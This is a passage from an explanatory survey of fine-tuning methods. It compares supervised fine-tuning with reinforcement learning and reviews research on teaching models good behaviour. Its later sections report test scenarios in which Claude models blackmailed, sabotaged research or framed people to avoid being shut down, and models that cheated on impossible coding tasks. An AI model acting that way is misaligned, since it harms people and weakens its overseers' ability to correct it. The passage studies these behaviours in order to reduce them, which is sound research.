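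where $n$ is the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ is the most reward that one conversation can earn, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different ways of behaving that the learner could adopt. With 1,000 demonstrations, 1,000 possible ways of behaving, $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the gap is at most 0.085, whether a conversation has 20 turns or 2,000. A real language model could behave in vastly more than 1,000 ways, so the number itself means little, but the length of the conversation doesn't appear in the formula at all.

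The proof uses the probability that the learner departs from the expert at least once in a conversation. This probability is the same whether the learner or the expert produces the conversation, because the two would produce identical conversations until the first departure. If a conversation grows from 20 turns to 40, the error rate per turn has to fall from 1% to about 0.5% for this probability to stay at 18%. That is plausible, since a longer demonstration also contains more turns to learn from.

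The result depends on four conditions:

- Training uses the log loss, as SFT does.
- The learner is capable of behaving exactly like the expert.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
- The total reward for a conversation has a fixed limit. If every turn can earn a point, the gap can grow in proportion to length, though not with its square.

Imitation is harder when people answer the same message in different ways. Halving the performance gap between the model and the demonstrators can then take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. If each turn is also rewarded separately, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the conversation's length.

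For chatbots, the most doubtful condition is that the learner could behave exactly like the expert. A crowdworker may know facts that the model doesn't, or remember what it is like to be ill. A learner that can't fully copy the expert has to make some mistakes. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues argue in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) that such a learner needs to interact with its environment to find out which mistakes are serious.

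To ensure that the condition held in their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same kind of neural network as the expert. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the learner did not perform significantly worse on longer tasks. But in the task closest to language, closing a sequence of brackets in the right order, it did worse as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the expert needing a more complex network for longer sequences.

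They also describe cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to length. For example, people might open conversations in endlessly different ways, while the right second message is always simple. A model that only imitates has to learn all the openings, but one that can try its own opening and then ask the expert what comes next may need just a few conversations.

### Three differences from SFT

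*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) sets out the two training objectives side by side. Reinforcement learning (RL) maximizes the expected reward of replies that the model writes,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x, y)],$$

while SFT minimizes the usual loss on replies from a fixed dataset.

When RL does better than imitation, the gain could have several sources, which researchers may overlook if they credit RL as a whole. The training data is *on-policy*, meaning that the model in training wrote it, so it includes the model's own mistakes. RL can also use negative feedback, which makes bad replies less likely. Rewards also vary in how well they measure quality. A program that checks a sum is almost always right, but a reward model trained on people's rankings may favor long answers.

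These features don't have to come together, as the methods covered so far show.

| Method | Who writes the training replies | Does training push bad replies down? | What determines which replies are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on demonstrations | People or another model | No | The writer and any reviewers |
| DAgger | An expert, in situations the model got into | No | The expert |
| Llama 2's rejection sampling | The model or an earlier version of it | No, developers discard them | A reward model |
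| ORPO on existing pairs | People or other models | Yes | Comparisons of replies |
| RLHF with PPO | The model | Yes | A reward model |
| RL on problems with checkable answers | The model | Yes | A program |

### Selecting good replies as a form of RL

Rejection sampling uses the ordinary SFT loss, yet it also improves the expected reward. Suppose a source produces reply $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$, and the reward $R(y)$ is 1 for a good reply and 0 for a bad one. Because $x \ge 1 + \log x$ for any positive number, a model $\pi$ has an expected reward of

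$$\sum_y \pi(y) R(y) \ge \sum_y \mu(y) R(y) \left(1 + \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\right).$$

On the right-hand side, training can change only the $\log \pi(y)$ of the good replies. SFT on those replies raises this quantity and therefore a lower bound on the expected reward.

For example, suppose a model gives two good replies with probability 0.2 each and a bad one with probability 0.6. Its expected reward and the bound are both 0.4. If developers keep only the good replies and train until each has a probability of 0.5, the expected reward rises to 1 but the bound rises only to 0.77. The bound gets looser as the model moves away from the one that generated its training data. Developers can tighten it again by drawing new replies from the updated model, as Meta did over several rounds with Llama 2.

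*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that dropping negative examples avoids a catastrophic failure they can cause in training, but also keeps the model close to the source of its data, which limits how much it can improve before it needs new samples. Ordinary SFT is the special case of this in which every reply counts as good and the source never changes. If the source is a group of crowdworkers, new samples are expensive, and they still don't show what the model itself gets wrong.

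### Summaries and instructions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to compare SFT and RLHF on two tasks closer to a chatbot's work, although neither was a multi-turn conversation. For the first task, they trained the model on about 120,000 Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then tested it on new posts and on news articles. The articles were *out of distribution*, or unlike the training data.

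The second task was following instructions, using models that other researchers had trained and whose SFT data came from an OpenAI model. The tests included instructions like those in training, a mixed set from other sources, and a harder set in which each instruction had several connected steps, such as summarizing the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance.

GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer. It chose RLHF's answers over the reference more often than SFT's on every test set, whether the inputs were familiar or not. A model can score higher on unfamiliar inputs just because it is better overall, so Kirk and colleagues also measured how far each model's score fell between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. RLHF and SFT had similar drops on news articles and the mixed instructions, but RLHF's drop was much smaller on the multi-step instructions.

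They also tested *best-of-16*, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. This involves no further training, so it shows what the reward model can contribute without RL. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summaries but worse on following instructions. For summaries, using the reward model to choose among SFT answers was therefore enough to explain RLHF's advantage over SFT.

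The human check on GPT-4's judgments weakens the case for RLHF on news articles. On a sample of 25 articles, GPT-4 preferred RLHF's summary to the reference 24% of the time and SFT's 8%. People preferred each model's summary to the reference 30% of the time. Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 agrees well with people, and it agreed with them on about 70% of individual comparisons. The sample is too small to show that the two models were equal, but people's preferences in it give no evidence that RLHF was better on news articles.

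Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF made summaries less varied. They had each model summarize each of 500 posts 16 times, and measured the variety of the wording, the meaning and the logical content. Among summaries of the same post, wording and meaning were much less varied after RLHF, but the variety of logical content barely changed. Summaries of different posts were also somewhat more alike after RLHF. Best-of-16 didn't have this effect on wording and meaning, so the reward model alone can't explain it.

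Kirk and colleagues tried to restore variety by increasing the penalty that keeps the RLHF model close to the SFT model, but the summaries got worse and even less varied. They found no meaningful difference in variety on the instruction task, though their measures suit short texts, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots' longer answers. The loss of variety hardly matters to a user who wants one good summary, but someone asking for ten story ideas would notice it.

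### A card game and a walk through a city

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) report a much larger difference, but on reasoning tasks with exact answers. They first trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal computation for each.

In the card game, the model has to make 24 from four cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the test, the prompt stated that they counted as 11, 12 and 13. With a queen, a two and two aces, the answer could be (10 + 2) × (1 + 1) under the old rule and 12 × 2 × 1 × 1 under the new one. The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to use "left" and "right".

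| Test with a changed rule | Before further training | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the share of individual steps the model got right. RL also did better when the rules stayed the same and the images changed. With training on routes in New York City, RL raised the model's success rate in cities around the world from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

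In both tasks a program checked the model's answers, so the reward was far more reliable than a reward model's score for a conversation. The program also returned feedback, and the model could try again. In the text version of the card game, RL improved results under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points with one. RL's advantage therefore came partly from letting the model use feedback to correct its errors, which the title's contrast between SFT and RL leaves out.

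RL also needed some SFT first. Without it, the base model wrote long, rambling answers from which the software couldn't extract a solution to reward, and every RL run failed. After too much SFT, the model had overlearned the old rule, and RL couldn't restore its performance under the new one. Chu and colleagues note that DeepSeek's researchers, who used a different base model, had managed without SFT.

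### Does SFT have to memorize?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of SFT's failure to generalize comes from training prompts that never vary. If every prompt says that a queen counts as 10, a model can ignore the rule and still get every answer right. When some prompts give a different value, the model has to read the rule to predict the answer. BlenderBot's developers had run into the same kind of shortcut with character descriptions.

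Lin and colleagues found that training on varied prompts helped SFT models handle new instructions without getting worse at familiar ones. Adding demonstrations of step-by-step reasoning also helped with harder problems, and the combination matched or beat their RL baselines. These results are strong evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorize, but weaker support for ordinary demonstrations, because developers have to know in advance what should vary. That is fairly easy when the thing that varies is the value of a queen in a card game, but much harder when it is everything users might say.

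Stopping training too early can also make SFT look bad. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), models trained on long worked solutions first got worse at other kinds of problem, then recovered and finally outperformed the base model. Better data and more capable base models also helped, while weaker models may have copied the length of the solutions without the reasoning. Longer training doesn't always help, though, since Chu and colleagues' models got worse under the new rules as SFT continued.

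*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) concerns models that handle both images and text. It accepts that RL has an advantage but proposes narrowing the gap by filtering the SFT data. It also cites evidence that small models can reason better after SFT on a stronger model's answers than after RL.

All this work concerns reasoning or images, so it doesn't show how a chatbot trained on varied human conversations would compare with one trained by RL. InstructGPT is a closer comparison for chatbots, but its two versions differed in their training prompts as well as their training method.

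### Forgetting earlier skills

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that a model forgets less under online RL, which keeps training on the model's latest replies, than under supervised fine-tuning (SFT). One plausible reason is that RL can build on good replies the model already gives. For example, a model might give a correct answer in its own style 30% of the time and a crowdworker's equally correct answer 0.1% of the time. RL can reinforce the model's own answer, whereas SFT has to make the crowdworker's answer likely. The crowdworker's answer starts with a loss of 6.9, compared with 1.2 for the model's own, and such a large change may disturb other things the model has learned.

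Kaplan and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier predictions greatly reduced forgetting during SFT. But training on the model's own replies does not always prevent forgetting. RLHF by itself weakened InstructGPT's reading comprehension more than demonstrations did.

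## Claude in ethical dilemmas: showing good behavior and explaining it

A model can learn to imitate good replies without learning why they are good, and then behave badly in a situation its training didn't cover. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 with the Claude 4 models. Their safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but people had begun using them as *agents*, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as email. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's researchers first tried demonstrations of good behavior, then demonstrations that also explained it. The second kind worked far better, though the explanations may not be the whole reason.

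### The tests and the likely cause

Each test puts the model in a fictional workplace, gives it a goal, and offers it a clearly unethical way to reach that goal or to avoid being shut down. The main measure is the average rate of misconduct on three tests, which cover blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. According to a shorter version of the post, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96% of the time.

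Kutasov and colleagues think it more likely that training failed to cover such situations than that it accidentally encouraged this behavior. In their view, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted the way its pretraining suggested an AI in such a story would. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Chat training had apparently tied good behavior to the Claude character, which the model partly dropped when the name changed.

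### Ten thousand examples of good behavior

The researchers began with demonstrations that closely matched the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and responded to them, and another model removed every transcript in which the assistant misbehaved. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Choosing transcripts with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well.

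The researchers then generated new responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt. The best version told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed the instruction before training, as Meta had done in Llama 2's context distillation, and misconduct fell to about 3%.

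The assistant behaves well in both sets, but in the second it says more about its reasons. In one sample from the first set, it weighs its goals at length, then says in a sentence or two that it rejects sabotage because that would compromise its integrity. In a sample from the second, it notes that changing performance data would falsify records and break the rules, then plans to object openly to the unfair way its performance is being judged.

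| Data used to fine-tune Claude Sonnet 4 | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with more discussion of values (about 30 million tokens) | about 3% |
| The same method with more data (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Ethical advice, without rewriting the users' messages | 2% |
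| Ethical advice, without rewriting the replies | 19% |

One reason discussing values could help is that the SFT loss covers every token in the reply. If a reply has 10 tokens that decline to sabotage a rival and 190 that explain why, 95% of the tokens in the loss train the model to write about honesty, rules and other people's interests, which are relevant in many other situations. If the model writes these considerations before it acts, they also become part of the context for its next step. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

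Training on dilemmas so close to the tests can fix the tested behavior without fixing the wider problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such dilemmas.

### Advice to people in dilemmas

The researchers therefore made a set of conversations in which the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. In one, a security architect for a power grid wants to let software cut off more of the network without human approval, because attacks now move faster than staff can respond. Claude declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests automating only actions that are easy to reverse.

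Claude wrote these conversations in six steps, working from its *constitution*, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem related to a section.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review and rewrite the message, for example to remove background that a real user wouldn't include.
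5. Answer it, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrite the answer to fit it better.

Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the tests. Kutasov and colleagues give the resulting misconduct rate as zero in one place, but their other figures imply about 1%. The model also did better on a broader automated assessment of its behavior. Skipping step 4 made little difference, but skipping step 6 left misconduct at 19%, only slightly lower than with no training.

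### What carries over to human writers

Claude wrote all these demonstrations, but the training step would be the same if people had written them. For a project with human writers, the most useful step to copy is probably the sixth, in which a second writer would rewrite every reply with the guidelines open. This goes further than the light corrections that Llama 2's reviewers made. ProsocialDialog had already required its crowdworkers to give reasons.

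The improvement may be smaller with human-written demonstrations, partly because Claude was learning replies close to its own, which may be easier than learning replies written by people. A single model also gives fairly consistent reasons, whereas a hundred crowdworkers might decline the same request for conflicting reasons.

Model-written data also has problems. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic transcripts of tool use, some of which came from an adversarial set. In tests, the fine-tuned model leaked confidential information more often, and filtering the harmful actions out of the transcripts did not meaningfully reduce this. Checking the assistant's actions in a transcript may therefore miss other things a model can learn from it.

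Repetition can cause trouble with either kind of writer. Google DeepMind researchers adapted Anthropic's methods to Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. In one early dataset, the assistant asked for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?" The researchers later used a language model to look for patterns across batches of transcripts. They also came to think that critiquing and rewriting replies was the most important stage, though they didn't test this systematically.

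### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues suspected that the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning, so they tried teaching the constitution directly. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts, reports and other documents about it. The researchers trained a base model on these documents as in pretraining, then fine-tuned it on a small set of general conversations so that it could chat.

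They also converted documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant answers with the same information. Models learned the contents of the constitution better from the documents than from the conversations. The researchers suggest that a model gets most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chats mainly how to use it. Training a model to state unfamiliar facts in a chat might teach it to make things up, as Schulman had warned.

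Other documents were stories in which an AI behaves well. A demonstration mostly shows what the assistant says and does, while a story can also describe a character's thoughts and reasons. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed the AI setting boundaries or handling self-criticism. None was specifically about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The best mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The researchers don't know whether the psychological themes mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

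To see whether the benefits would last, Kutasov and colleagues applied reinforcement learning (RL) aimed at harmlessness to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of which had trained on the constitution documents. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out better behaved kept their lead throughout. However, this RL encouraged the same kind of behavior as the documents. The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks rewarded cheating.

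They also caution that their tests cover a limited set of situations, that they experimented mainly on small and mid-sized Claude models, and that other developers might get different results. Anthropic writes that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Haiku 4.5 was trained on similar dilemmas and newer models' pretraining data may have included descriptions of the test.

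### Demonstrations that fit two rules

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Model Spec Midtraining* that good demonstrations can fail because they usually fit several underlying rules. In their example chats, the assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. It might prefer affordable things or American things. The bicycles below are an added example in which these two rules lead to different choices.

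| Choice | Prefer affordable things | Prefer American things |
|---|---|---|
| Cream cheese or Brie (in the training data) | Cream cheese | Cream cheese |
| A cheap imported bicycle or an expensive American one (new) | The imported one | The American one |

Bayes' rule shows why more chats about cheese don't help. If $A$ is the rule about affordable things, $B$ is the rule about American things and $D$ is the set of demonstrations, then

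$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)}.$$

Suppose a model following either rule makes the choice that fits the rule 90% of the time. Each cheese demonstration then has a probability of 0.9 under both rules, so the last fraction is 1 however many demonstrations there are. Both rules also give the same SFT loss, −log 0.9 ≈ 0.11 per choice. Whichever rule was more likely before fine-tuning remains more likely afterwards.

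A few examples that are less ambiguous can change this. Suppose $A$ starts 1,000 times as likely as $B$. A demonstration in which the assistant picks the American bicycle has probability 0.1 under $A$ and 0.9 under $B$, so it divides the odds of $A$ over $B$ by 9. Four such demonstrations divide the odds by 6,561, which makes $B$ more than six times as likely as $A$. A neural network doesn't literally do this calculation, but the experiments below show a similar pattern.

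### Teaching the rule first

Before fine-tuning, Li and colleagues trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about how the assistant should behave. One set of documents explained the assistant's cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train both copies on identical chats about cheese. The copy given the affordability explanation came to prefer more affordable art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* adds that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, not just mention both.

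The researchers then tested the method, *model spec midtraining*, in scenarios like Anthropic's, in which an agent can do harm to avoid being replaced. This time the documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort an AI's judgment, and encouraged calm about its impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges with a user, without tools. For comparison, the researchers trained another version only on demonstrations, with written-out reasoning added.

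| Model | Misconduct before training | Demonstrations with reasoning | Documents, then demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Training on both documents and demonstrations worked better than training on either alone. With the documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for similar results. But when the researchers used up to 80,000 demonstrations that included reasoning, Qwen3 got close to zero misconduct without the documents, so for that model the documents mainly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

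The documents also covered the temptation that the tests measure, so these results are weaker evidence about unforeseen kinds of misconduct. One of the researchers explains in a comment on a forum copy of *Model Spec Midtraining* that the models in these tests had already learned to follow instructions, whereas the method normally starts from a base model. The Decoder notes that the researchers studied only one kind of misconduct and didn't test whether the effect persists after RL.

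Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effect can be fragile. Their models chose ships for trading runs. Some were trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. After further training on 8,192 demonstrations that fitted both motives, the first group's main model followed the charter 90% of the time when the motives conflicted, and the second group's main model chose profit 92% of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that favored the opposite motive, these rates fell to 13% and 46%. The model that had mostly stopped following the charter still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before.

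They also demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules and described the other two only in the documents. The largest model followed those two rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the charter documents. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. Describing a rule in the documents helped, but much less reliably than demonstrating it.

Evidence is mixed on whether documents about good behavior help without matching demonstrations. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding documents about well-behaved AIs to a small model's pretraining cut its misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and some of the effect lasted through later training. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 similar documents and then trained it to reason. On tests of agents, the model did no better than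 one trained on documents about badly behaved AIs or one trained on neither kind. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so the model had no demonstrations that the documents could help it interpret.

### Rewarding beneficial behavior

OpenAI has also studied whether good behavior spreads when developers reward it directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues generated realistic conversations to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, each conversation with its own criteria for a good reply. In one conversation, a user writing about a remedy for Crohn's disease asks about a study that the assistant cited earlier but nobody can find. A good reply retracts the claim without inventing new sources.

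These conversations made up 5% of the model's RL data. The model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 tests that weren't part of this training, and it scored an average of 9.1 percentage points higher across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on 3.

The researchers also trained a version whose special conversations were all about health. It did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Another version, whose special conversations excluded health and science, still improved on health questions. This is some of the best evidence that training on good behavior in one area can improve it in others. But the study used RL, so it doesn't show that imitating good replies would have equally broad effects.

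Some of the improvement came with an increase in refusals, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. Refusals can't explain all of it, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused. The model also doesn't seem to have merely learned to recognize tests, since it improved on 14 of 16 evaluations that used real users' conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that their many tests may partly measure the same underlying honesty they trained the model to show.

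### Better replies, more varied situations or reasons

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. More varied situations, or replies that were better in some other way, could also explain their results.

The variety of situations probably explains little of the drop in misconduct. Training on the same ethical-advice situations without the final rewrite left misconduct at 19%. Jagadeesh and colleagues similarly kept their special conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the beneficial traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the original method improved results on seven. Variety can still help somewhat. Claude improved slightly faster on the dilemmas when Anthropic added descriptions of unneeded tools and more complex system prompts to its harmlessness RL.

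It's harder to rule out that the replies improved in ways other than their reasons. For the 3% result, the researchers generated entirely new replies under an instruction that also called for honesty, openness and respect for human decisions. The final rewrite of the advice could also have changed a reply's tone, accuracy or recommendation along with its reasons. Kutasov and colleagues didn't test replies of the same length that recommended the same actions but gave different reasons or none.

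Li and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of giving reasons. They wrote three guides with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one added more detailed rules. They used the same amount of training data for each guide. Both explanations and extra detail reduced misconduct, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this 20% of the time with plain rules, 12% with detailed rules and 2% with explained rules.

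But Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained another model on the same rules with and without reasons and found little difference in its honesty or misconduct. Their reasons tied the rules to American interests, so other reasons might have worked better. Explanations also help with rating text, a simpler task that is very different from resisting temptation. In *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025), models trained on examples with explanations nearly always rated text more accurately than models trained without them.

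Even if models do learn from reasons, people may find it hard to predict what else those reasons will change. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained models on one value at a time and measured how their adherence to other values changed. Similarity between the values' written descriptions barely predicted these changes (correlation 0.05). Similarity in the model's internal activity when it applied the values predicted them better (0.45). Training a model on one value may have little effect on another with a similar description, so developers still need to test the model in situations that their explanations were supposed to cover.
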